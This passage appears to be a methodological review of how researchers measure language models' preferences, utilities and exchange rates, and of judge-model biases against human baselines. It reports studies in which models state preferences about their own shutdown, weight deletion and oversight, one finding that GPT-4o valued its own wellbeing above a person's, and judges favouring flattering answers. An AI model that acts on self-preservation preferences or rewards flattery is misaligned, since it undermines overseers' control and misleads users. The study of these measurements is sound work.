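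They also tested **transitivity**: if a model prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it should prefer *x* to *z*. If it prefers *z* to *x* instead, the choices form a cycle, and no ranking can reproduce all three. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles, so random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models. For GPT-4o they report a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10.

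Their central claim is that coherence increases with scale. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. But MMLU measures capability, which depends on training as well as size. Part of the increase could also come from models handling the task better. A small model that often misreads the options would look incoherent even if it described its preferences consistently in ordinary conversation.

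**Utility convergence** is the claim that more capable models have more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of models by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and found that it rose with capability. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but did not test that. Measurement noise may also contribute. If two models had identical preferences but random error made up 40% of the variation in each set of scores, the scores would correlate at about 0.6. Cutting the error to 10% would raise the correlation to 0.9 without any change in the preferences. Larger models answer more consistently, so their scores would converge somewhat even if their preferences did not.

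Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the distances between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order. If they are, a gamble with a 50% chance of each of two outcomes should have a utility halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. The average deviation from this rule fell as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874. This is stronger evidence for a usable scale than transitivity alone, which concerns only the order.

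### What later studies found

Later work has reproduced this coherence in newer models. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) collected ten answers from GPT-5.1 on each of the 10,296 possible pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. Only 0.22% of sampled triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the observed preferences. The scenarios may have made coherence easier to achieve, because Autenrieth wrote them in sets of three, with one following a teaching principle, one neutral and one violating the principle. A model that recognises good teaching could order many of these pairs without a detailed ranking of the principles.

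Zhou and Ackerman fitted separate utility scales for religions, animal species, countries and policies in each of their seven models. These scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model by current standards, reached 93.6%. High coherence therefore no longer requires a very large model, at least when all the outcomes are of one kind.

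However, the coherent scales did not predict how well the models worked. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was in a writing or translation competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who did not see the incentive favoured the work done for the preferred outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons on the same tasks, so the judges could detect better work. A model might still act on its ranking in other ways, such as through the advice it gives, but a scale that fits its choices well is not evidence that it will try harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

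The broad ordering also seems fairly robust. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes in five settings, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, although the exchange rates between outcomes varied much more.

### From utilities to exchange rates

An **exchange rate** is the number of units of one good that have the same utility as one unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues first fitted a utility to each outcome of the form "*N* units of *X*", such as a number of people saved in a particular country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each good:

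*U*(*N* of *X*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. The slope *a* sets that amount, and *b* is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0.

To find the rate between *X* and *Y*, set their utilities equal. If the slopes are the same,

*a* ln *N*(X) + *b*(X) = *a* ln *N*(Y) + *b*(Y),

and rearranging gives

*N*(X) / *N*(Y) = e^((*b*(Y) − *b*(X)) / *a*).

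If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity: one life might match three elsewhere, while a hundred lives match a thousand.

Mazeika and colleagues used curves like these to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures are much less certain than the rankings behind them, because the utility gap appears in an exponent. An error of δ in the gap multiplies the exchange rate by e^(δ/*a*). With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.3 multiplies or divides the rate by e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, so an estimate of ten to one could be about 2 to 1 or 45 to 1.

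The next table expresses this as the rate at which a language model picks one life in country *Y* over one life in country *X*, assuming Thurstonian variances of 1.

| Choice of *Y* over *X* | Utility gap | Rate if *a* = 1 | Rate if *a* = 0.5 | Rate if *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 63% | 0.47 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 71% | 0.78 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 50 |

With the lowest slope, a rate of ten to one means choosing *Y* only 63% of the time when the numbers are equal. If that percentage were eight percentage points lower or higher, the rate would be 2.4 or 50. An estimate from a single pair with 20 answers would have a standard error of about 11 points. A real fit is more precise because it pools many pairs, but the low slope still multiplies whatever error remains.

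When the slope is low, the model's choices respond weakly to the number of lives, so even a small preference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate. Researchers should report the slope and the choice rate at equal quantities. They should also calculate the error margin for the logarithm of the exchange rate, which makes the margin a factor, as in "ten to one, give or take a factor of four".

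Fitting the curve also adds error. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, so the data points for an accepted good could typically miss the curve by as much as √0.05 ≈ 0.22. At a slope of 0.2, moving the whole curve by that amount would triple the rate. The errors at different points partly cancel, so the fitted curve should be more accurate than any single point.

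Trhlik and colleagues instead calculated exchange rates as the ratio of two utilities, which depends on where zero is. For example, utilities of 2 and 1 give a ratio of 2, but adding 1 to both gives a ratio of 1.5 without changing any predicted choice. They therefore fixed the outcome "no change" at zero in every setting. Their rates still aren't directly comparable with those from the logarithmic curves, which use the difference between utilities and so don't depend on where zero is.

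The meaning of "trade" is also uncertain. The model chooses which of two states of the world it prefers, without being told that the people in the rejected option will die. It could treat the options as two pieces of news. Its answers would still produce a smooth curve and a precise-looking rate, but they wouldn't show that it would sacrifice ten people to save one.

### What a good fit does not prove

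A good fit shows that a small set of scores can predict answers to one kind of question. It may be weak evidence about the close calls that matter most. If 60% of the test pairs were obvious and the scores predicted all of them, 80% accuracy on the rest would give 92% overall, so researchers should report close pairs separately. They should also compare predicted and observed choice rates, because this accuracy measure counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one.

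The question format can also create an order. One wording that Blumer and colleagues tried led a model to sort names alphabetically. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a related problem in the choices about lives in different countries. The model ranked some countries above others when it had to choose, but its preferences became more uniform when it could say it was indifferent.

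This result may arise because a forced choice turns very slight differences into a full ranking, or because the neutral option gives the model a safe answer that hides a real preference. The experiment can't determine which explanation is right, but it shows that the strength of the ranking depends on the answers available. Researchers should use the forced format to learn what a system does when it must choose, and include a neutral option to learn whether it would volunteer a preference.

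Different kinds of question may not fit one scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models' numerical answers to several types of question could come from a single set of dollar values, and rejected this for all six. The disagreements were often large compared with the price, and sometimes reversed which offer the model preferred. The study used 15 answers per question. It did not compare numerical answers with forced choices, so it doesn't show that forced-choice scales are inconsistent. Researchers need to test whether stated prices agree with other judgements before combining them.

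Comparing two language models is also difficult because scales fitted separately don't share a zero point or a unit. If each model's average utility is set to 0, a positive score means only that the outcome is above that model's average. If one model scores two outcomes at 1 and −1 and another scores them at 2 and −2, the larger gap might reflect more consistent answers rather than a stronger preference.

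The temperature setting shows how arbitrary the unit can be. For a model that answers with a single letter, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the log-odds between the two letters. A choice the model made 80% of the time is now made 94% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry gap grows from 1.39 to 2.77, although the model's parameters are the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, but stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change a correlation.

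Fixing "no change" at 0 for both models gives their scores the same zero point, but the units can still differ. Regression weights have the same problem, since a model that answers more randomly will have smaller weights on everything. It is safer to compare how the models rank the outcomes, or to give both models the same pairs under the same settings and compare how often they choose each option. The second method also works for people and gives the excess preference directly in percentage points.

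## How much of a measured preference belongs to the model

Fitted scores may predict a model's answers to one kind of question but not to another. **Reliability** is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, so it depends on what counts as a repeat. Asking the same question again tests only whether the model's sampled answers are stable. A stricter test is whether a second, equally reasonable instrument gives the same **profile**, or pattern of scores across the outcomes. If a model ranks free time above criticism in forced choices but below it on a ramp, the ranking depends on the instrument as well as the model.

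### Splitting the variance

**Generalisability theory**, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, is a way to estimate how much of a measured preference belongs to the model. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory separately estimates the error from each source, such as raters, test items or occasions. Older test theory combines all error into a single term.

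Suppose a researcher scores several models on several outcomes, using several instruments and repeating each measurement. Differences between the scores can come from five sources:

- **Outcome:** every model scores free time highly on every instrument.
- **Model by outcome:** one model scores free time higher than the other models do, whichever instrument the researcher uses.
- **Instrument by outcome:** one instrument gives free time a higher score for every model.
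- **Model by instrument by outcome:** one model scores free time higher than the others do, but only on one instrument.
- **Residual:** the same model, instrument and outcome give different scores on different repeats.

A claim that two models have different preferences needs model-by-outcome variance, because only those differences survive a change of instrument. The **generalisability coefficient** *G* compares this variance, σ²(MO), with the error that remains after averaging over *n*ᵢ instruments and *n*ᵣ repeats:

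*G* = σ²(MO) / (σ²(MO) + σ²(MIO)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(residual)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ)).

Here σ²(MIO) is the variance of the three-way combination. The formula omits instrument-by-outcome variance because those effects shift every model equally and cancel out when all the models face the same instruments. *G* runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between two studies of the same models if each drew its own set of instruments.

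The formula also shows how a larger study would reduce error. Extra repeats reduce only the residual term, while extra instruments reduce both error terms. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses such projections to decide whether an audit of brand recommendations needs more repeats, more models or both.

### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

In August 2026, Hung applied the theory to eight models and 15 outcomes related to the possible welfare of AI systems, such as shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. The five instruments were a forced choice, a ramp with numerical costs, a ramp with costs described in words, a stated exchange rate, and a **self-prediction**, in which the model predicts a choice it is about to make. Each model went through every combination five times, for a total of 11,400 calls.

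The instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores within each instrument. The analysis therefore compares only the pattern of scores across outcomes and can't detect whether a model rates everything highly.

Some models gave far fewer usable answers than others:

| Model | Access | Valid answers | Main causes of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 100.0% | None |
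| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 99.5% | Malformed replies |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 98.9% | Malformed replies |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 98.6% | Malformed replies |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 98.5% | Errors |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 91.1% | Malformed replies |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 63.3% | Refusals (18.4%), malformed replies (14.7%) |
| Hermes 3 70B | Open-weight | 37.1% | Malformed replies (54.3%) |

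The format also affected the share of valid answers, which was 71.9% for the stated exchange rate and 92.3% for the verbal ramp. A model's refusal rate on one instrument is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate on another.

Hung's method needs a score in every cell, so the main analysis left out Llama, Claude and Hermes, which had missing scores. Hung chose the original eight models so that openness would not coincide with country of origin, but the remaining five were two proprietary American models and three open-weight Chinese ones. Any difference between those two groups could come from either factor.

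These five models gave the following variances:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these sources, model by outcome and model by instrument by outcome, distinguish one model's profile from another's. Together they total 0.2242, of which the three-way combination accounts for 0.1963, or 87.6%. Only the other 12.4%, from model by outcome, would remain if the instrument changed.

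With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

*G* = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 ≈ 0.348.

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient falls to 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.051. More repeats of that instrument could not raise it above 0.124, because they don't reduce the three-way variance. Hung calculated that a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

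Instruments would seem to disagree somewhat even if they all measured the same thing, since each estimates its scores with error. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same fixed profile for each model. The instrument's share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so estimation error can't account for a share of 87.6%.

The result also doesn't depend on any one part of the data. The share stayed between 78.4% and 93.4% when Hung removed any single model or instrument. The models removed included Gemini, whose exchange-rate answers were nearly all zero, so standardising could have magnified the few differences among them. The share was 77.7% without four outcomes that fitted the verbal ramp poorly.

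### Why the instruments disagreed

Instruments gave similar results when their questions were nearly the same. Averaged over all eight models, the profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

The negative correlation could be a mistake. Hung had to write the favourable version of the verbal ramp, and an error in its direction would reverse the correlation's sign. Such an error wouldn't explain the lack of correlation with the numerical ramp, whose wording came from earlier research.

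Another possibility is that forced choices and ramps are both sound measurements, but of different kinds of choice. Researchers would then have to report which kind they measured, because the question of what the model prefers would have no single answer.

Five instruments are also a small and uneven sample. Forced choice and self-prediction are nearly the same instrument, so five distinct instruments would probably have agreed less. The projection of 38 instruments is therefore a rough guide at best.

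The low coefficient doesn't mean that each model's own ranking is mostly noise. It concerns differences between models, and the five models ranked the outcomes fairly similarly when Hung averaged over instruments, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. To judge how well the study measured one model's own ranking, the outcome variance that models share should count as signal, and the instrument-by-outcome variance should count as error:

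(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.2162 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) ≈ 0.65.

The same calculation gives 0.21 for one instrument and one repeat. A model's broad ranking is therefore easier to measure than its differences from other models, but one instrument is not enough for either.

### Which outcomes gave stable differences

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome. Human oversight (0.894) was the only outcome above 0.80, a common minimum for decisions about an individual case. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) passed 0.70, a common minimum for research, but shutdown (0.305) did not.

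Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. Their estimated variance between models was negative, which can happen by chance when the true variance is small. Hung set these estimates to zero, as is standard and as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) also does.

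A high coefficient for human oversight means that the models differed from each other in the same way across instruments. It doesn't show that any of them wants oversight. A low coefficient can occur because the differences between models change from one instrument to another or because the models give similar scores. For weight deletion, the model-by-instrument variance was 0.683, the largest of any outcome, so which model scored it highest depended heavily on the instrument. For running as parallel copies, the five models gave similar scores, with a variance between models of 0.005 and a model-by-instrument variance of 0.029.

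Hung's paper is a single-author preprint from a short research sprint, and he collected the data through one gateway in 102 minutes. Replies about shutdown or memory may also be unusually unstable, or depend on what developers have trained models to say about themselves. Preferences between products or writing styles could be more consistent across instruments.

Five models are too few for a precise coefficient. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated one for the safety scores of six models on four benchmarks and got 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, despite having more than 60,000 scored answers. Scoring more answers from the same few models adds little information about how models in general vary. Hung's 0.348 could also be far from the value a larger set of models would give.

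### Results from other kinds of measurement

Other studies have found that the measurement method can also have large effects outside welfare questions. Gringras gave models the same benchmark items with and without answer options, and scores on three benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of that difference could come from scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones.

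*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) analysed scores from probes trained on models' activations and found that the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The wrapper, meaning the text around each test item, mattered much more, and its interaction with the model was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item. An unlimited number of test items would raise the reliability coefficient only to 0.021, compared with 0.541 for an unlimited number of wrappers. Averaging over wrappers also shrank the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of four models from 0.102 to 0.023, so most of the apparent difference between them came from the choice of wrapper.

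Prompts don't always have this much influence. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three prompts (a plain one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one supplying reference material) as a sample of those people commonly use, and attributed little of the variance to them. But those prompts were different ways of doing one task, and the study was meant to distinguish the items that models rated, whereas Hung wanted to distinguish the models.

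### The task around the question

A model usually chooses between two countries or outcomes as part of a larger task, such as writing an article or a script. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models in June 2026 to see whether this context changes their preferences, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. They asked each question either on its own or inside one of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the main experiments, the model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

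In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For each model and trait, they tested whether choices differed between the two contexts in each of ten pairs, which gave 300 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 111 of them (37%), while chance alone would produce about 15. The share ranged from 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

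Rewording the question had less effect than changing the context. On Llama 3.3 70B, Trhlik and colleagues found that the context changed the choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, a paraphrase in 3 of 30, and a different temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce. These counts show how often they detected a change, not how large it was. A significant result in 37% of the context comparisons doesn't mean that 37% of choices changed.

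In the second experiment, the broad ordering of the fitted utilities barely changed between contexts, partly because some comparisons were easy, such as a nuclear war against a gift of money. Contexts agreed less on outcomes within the same category. For outcomes about human lives, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88, and for Qwen3 30B it fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

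Exchange rates moved more than rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The typical change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Each outcome appeared in 980 choices per context, so sampling noise probably explains little of the median shift. The most extreme values, some above 100 times, are less trustworthy because a ratio becomes unstable when the utility in its denominator is close to zero.

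Some of these shifts affected conclusions that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death, for deaths in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Asking the question on its own doesn't remove the influence of context either. It produced utility rankings that differed from the rest more than those from any other context except the Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues didn't establish why context has this effect. The model's preferences might change with the task, or the model might choose what it expects the author of a Reddit post or school essay to say.

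### Changing the model and changing the question

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and concluded that the choice of model affects the results more than the wording of the prompt does.

Their main task described a traveller's age, education and departure airport, then listed 300 airports in the United States. The model had to write out a probability for each destination the traveller might choose. To compare two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, Huang and colleagues used the **Jensen–Shannon divergence**:

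JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*), with *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2.

KL(*p*‖*m*) is the average of ln(*p*/*m*) over the destinations, weighted by *p*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions that share no destinations. If one model puts all its probability on Chicago and another splits its probability evenly between Chicago and Denver, the divergence between them is 0.216.

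Replacing one Llama model with another of a different size gave average divergences from 0.36 to 0.50. Changes to the prompt gave smaller ones:

| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Summer or winter travel | 0.10 |
| Describing the traveller or not | 0.13 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Regional or hub airport | 0.31 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 405B | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B or either larger model | 0.47 to 0.50 |

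Every prompt change in the table alters more than the wording, since a traveller of a different age could sensibly choose different destinations. Huang and colleagues reworded the prompt in five ways and found that summary measures such as the number of destinations varied by about 10%, but they don't report a divergence that could go in the table.

The evidence that the model matters more is also weaker than it looks in the table. The interval for the two larger Llama models overlaps those for age and airport, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The Llama figures are averages over 20 kinds of traveller, while the Qwen and Mistral figures come from one setting. In a single setting, changing model size gave divergences of 0.14 to 0.33 across the three families, almost the same range as the prompt changes did.

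Two runs of the smallest Llama model, the 8B, on the same prompt differed by 0.483 on average. That is about as much as the 8B differed from the larger models, so its apparent disagreement with them may be mostly noise. Runs of the same larger model differed by only 0.15 to 0.17, so the 0.36 difference between the two larger models is probably real.

Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B by asking it 300 times to name a single destination, instead of asking for all the probabilities at once. At a temperature of 0.2, it named Chicago O'Hare every time, whereas its written probabilities had covered 35 destinations. The results of the two methods differed by 0.64 on a scale that runs to 1, or about 0.44 on the scale in the table. Changing the method therefore had about as much effect as changing the model, although this test used only one model and one departure airport.

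These findings are compatible with Hung's, partly because rewording a question is a much smaller change than replacing a forced choice with a ramp. More importantly, a study with one instrument can't separate differences that belong to the models from differences that appear only on that instrument. In Hung's data, the two kinds of difference add up to a variance of 0.2242, and only 12.4% of it would carry over to another instrument. So two models can differ greatly on one instrument even if that difference predicts little about how they differ on another.

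### From stated preferences to behaviour

Even a preference profile that holds across several ways of asking might not predict what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman provide the most direct test of this, using seven models and four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Working for an outcome the model ranked highly did not clearly improve the result in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a direct appeal for effort did so in 25.

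They also checked several explanations for the lack of an effect. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't increase the difference in quality. Models did no better for a highly ranked outcome, even saving 1,000 lives, than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference. The overall result doesn't rule out a small effect.

The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work they produced when the prompt named no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the lower win rate may reflect a learned response to harmful requests more than the models' fitted utilities.

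Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it performs a task. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

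### Checks for a comparison of models

The checks a comparison needs depend on the claim. A developer who always uses the same judge prompt mainly needs to know how each model behaves with that prompt. A broader claim, that one model prefers something more than another model does, should pass these checks:

- **Missing answers:** Researchers should give every model the same items and settings, and report valid answers by model and format. If a model answers 63.3% of questions and picks option A in 60% of those, its rate over all questions could be anywhere from 38% to 75%, depending on how it would have answered the rest.
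- **Repeated runs:** The gap between two models should be clearly larger than the gap between two runs of the same model.
- **A second instrument:** The difference should keep its direction on an instrument of another type. Self-prediction is a weak check on forced choice because the two are so similar, whereas a ramp is a stronger one.
- **Wording and context:** Researchers should vary both, and report the difference between models in each context as well as the average. They should treat the question on its own as one more context.
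- **Uncertainty:** A reliability coefficient needs an interval that reflects the number of models. A simulation in which the instruments agree perfectly shows how much disagreement would appear by chance.
- **Behaviour:** If the claim is about what a model will recommend, refuse or work towards, researchers should measure that behaviour directly.

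## Comparing models' judgements of text with human judgements

To tell whether a model differs from people, researchers need a human baseline from the same items and the same question, because comparing models with each other can't show this. Any error in the baseline carries over into the excess preference, so collecting it takes as much care as testing the model.

### Building a human baseline

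The answers that raters are allowed to give can change the result. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models prefer text written by models to text written by people. They told the models to choose one of two texts but let their human raters answer "no preference". They kept the "no preference" answers in the total when calculating how often people chose the model's text, but left out model replies that made no clear choice when calculating the models' rate.

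The next table shows how often people chose the model's text under three ways of handling the "no preference" answers.

| Model-written text | Kept in the total (as published) | Dropped | Counted as half a choice for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 46% | 53% | 53% |
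| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 60% | 65% | 64% |

For GPT-3.5's abstracts, which text people seem to prefer depends on the method. GPT-3.5 chose these abstracts 52% of the time, so its excess preference is 6 points using the published human figure but −1 point if the "no preference" answers are dropped. The product results are more robust, since people mostly chose the human description under all three methods.

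A baseline also needs several raters per item, because disagreement between raters limits how well any model can score. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people would choose the same answer. Two raters would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gave the majority view would match a single rater 80% of the time and match the majority of three raters about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). No model could do better without information about the particular raters. A model can therefore score higher against single raters than two raters agree with each other, just by learning the most common view.

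*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides enough information to estimate such a ceiling. Its benchmark translates English sentences into another language and back, and three small proprietary models score how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists also scored 300 of these results. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 among the linguists and 0.82 among the models. The linguists' average scores correlated with the models' at 0.78.

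If alpha approximates the reliability *r* of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). That is about 0.87 for the three linguists and 0.93 for the three models. The expected correlation between the two averages is then at most √(0.87 × 0.93) ≈ 0.90. Random error therefore explains about half of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect correlation, and the rest suggests that the models and linguists judged somewhat different things. The correlation may also be higher than it would be in normal use, where most translations score near the top. The sample contained equal numbers of low and high scores, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation.

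Finally, the researcher should say who the raters were. For *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 annotators at the data company Toloka compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On naturalness, they called 95.1% of the French pairs ties but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. The answers differed between languages, but part of such a large gap may come from how a few annotators used the tie option. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it, so the data can't be used to measure how often two raters would have agreed.

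### Matching the majority and matching the spread of views

A model can match the majority on every item and still misrepresent how people's views are divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A on each pair. A model that always picks A matches the majority every time and a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that picks A 70% of the time reproduces the split exactly, but it matches the majority only 70% of the time and a random person 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model that never picks the minority's answer therefore scores higher on ordinary accuracy.

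The difference matters most when views differ by group. If the 70% are younger readers and the 30% are older ones, the first model always picks what the younger readers prefer. This may be acceptable for a judge that has to pick one winner, but not for a model used in place of a survey. Testing for this requires many raters per item and some information about who they are.

Majority voting can also distort the baseline for a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues' human rate of 20.9% for jargon counts the majority vote of three raters on each pair. If every pair had split people in the same proportion, about 29% of individual votes would have been for jargon, and the reward models' excess preference over that baseline would be about 18 points instead of 26.6. If raters had been unanimous on every pair, the individual and majority baselines would be the same.

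### Subtracting what other judges do

Excess preference compares one model with people. To find out whether a judge favours its own model family, researchers also need **control judges**, which are models from other families that judge the same pairs. Suppose a judge picks its own family's answers 62% of the time, people pick them 50% of the time, and control judges pick them 55% of the time:

- the judge's excess preference is 62 − 50 = 12 points;
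- the control judges' excess preference is 55 − 50 = 5 points;
- the family-specific excess is 12 − 5 = 7 points.

Unrelated models share 5 of the 12 points, perhaps because they also prefer longer answers, so only the other 7 could come from the family relationship. When the judge, the controls and the humans all judge the same pairs, the human rate cancels out and the family-specific excess is 62 − 55. This excess therefore doesn't show whether the judge is closer to people than the controls are, so researchers should also report the 12-point gap between the judge and the human rate.

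The control judges also have to be competent. Suppose people choose a family's answers 65% of the time because those answers are better, and the related judge does the same. Four of six control judges also choose them 65% of the time, but the other two pick at random and so choose them 50% of the time. The controls average 60%, which gives the related judge a family-specific excess of 5 points even though it agrees perfectly with people.

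### Length and style

The paired rewrites from Bharadwaj and colleagues covered five features of style.

| Feature | What the rewrite added | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Extra words with little new information | 100 from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers |
| Structure | Numbered or bulleted lists | The same source |
| Jargon | Technical terms in place of plain ones | The same source |
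| Agreeableness | Praise for the user and agreement with their opinion | 100 generated questions that express an opinion |
| Vagueness | Many general claims in place of a few specific ones | 78 human-written questions about language technology and 22 generated ones |

The four open-weight reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, where they differed on more than half of the pairs, and least often on structure. The reward models picked the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. They chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, but often on different pairs.

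Three proprietary judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) showed a different pattern. They chose the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. This doesn't show that proprietary models are more susceptible to flattery, because the judges and the four reward models also evaluate answers in different ways, and the reward models all learned from the same preference data.

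That collection may explain some of the reward models' behaviour. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, which is much closer to this figure than to the 20.9% from the raters in the experiment. One possible reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with more precise content, while the rewrites added only the terms. A reward model that learned to score jargon highly as a sign of expertise would then misjudge the rewrites.

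Further training on examples that penalised the features reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so much of it remained.

### Length bias in seven languages

Mikhailov and colleagues studied length in unaltered answers from five models. They counted a tie as half a choice for each answer and averaged the results over the two orders in which the answers were shown. The twelve model judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people, and ten of the twelve had a positive excess preference.

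For overall quality, the excess was −0.2 points when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. An answer twice as long usually contains more information too, so the judges might have been rewarding content that the annotators valued less. The rewritten pairs are better evidence that length itself has an effect.

Four of the judges are proprietary: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini. Eight are open-weight, but the three smallest (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 mini) often gave no usable verdict. The table averages the published results for each group. Agreement is the share of all verdicts that matched the human label, with missing verdicts counted as wrong.

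| Language | Excess for longer answers: proprietary | Larger open-weight | Small open-weight | Agreement with people: proprietary | Larger open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +6.1 | +10.0 | +5.3 | 50% | 55% |
| French | +4.2 | +6.0 | −3.1 | 58% | 52% |
| Hindi | +1.8 | −0.8 | −12.5 | 79% | 71% |
| Norwegian | +9.6 | +9.8 | +6.5 | 55% | 56% |
| Spanish | +12.1 | +9.8 | +3.1 | 59% | 59% |
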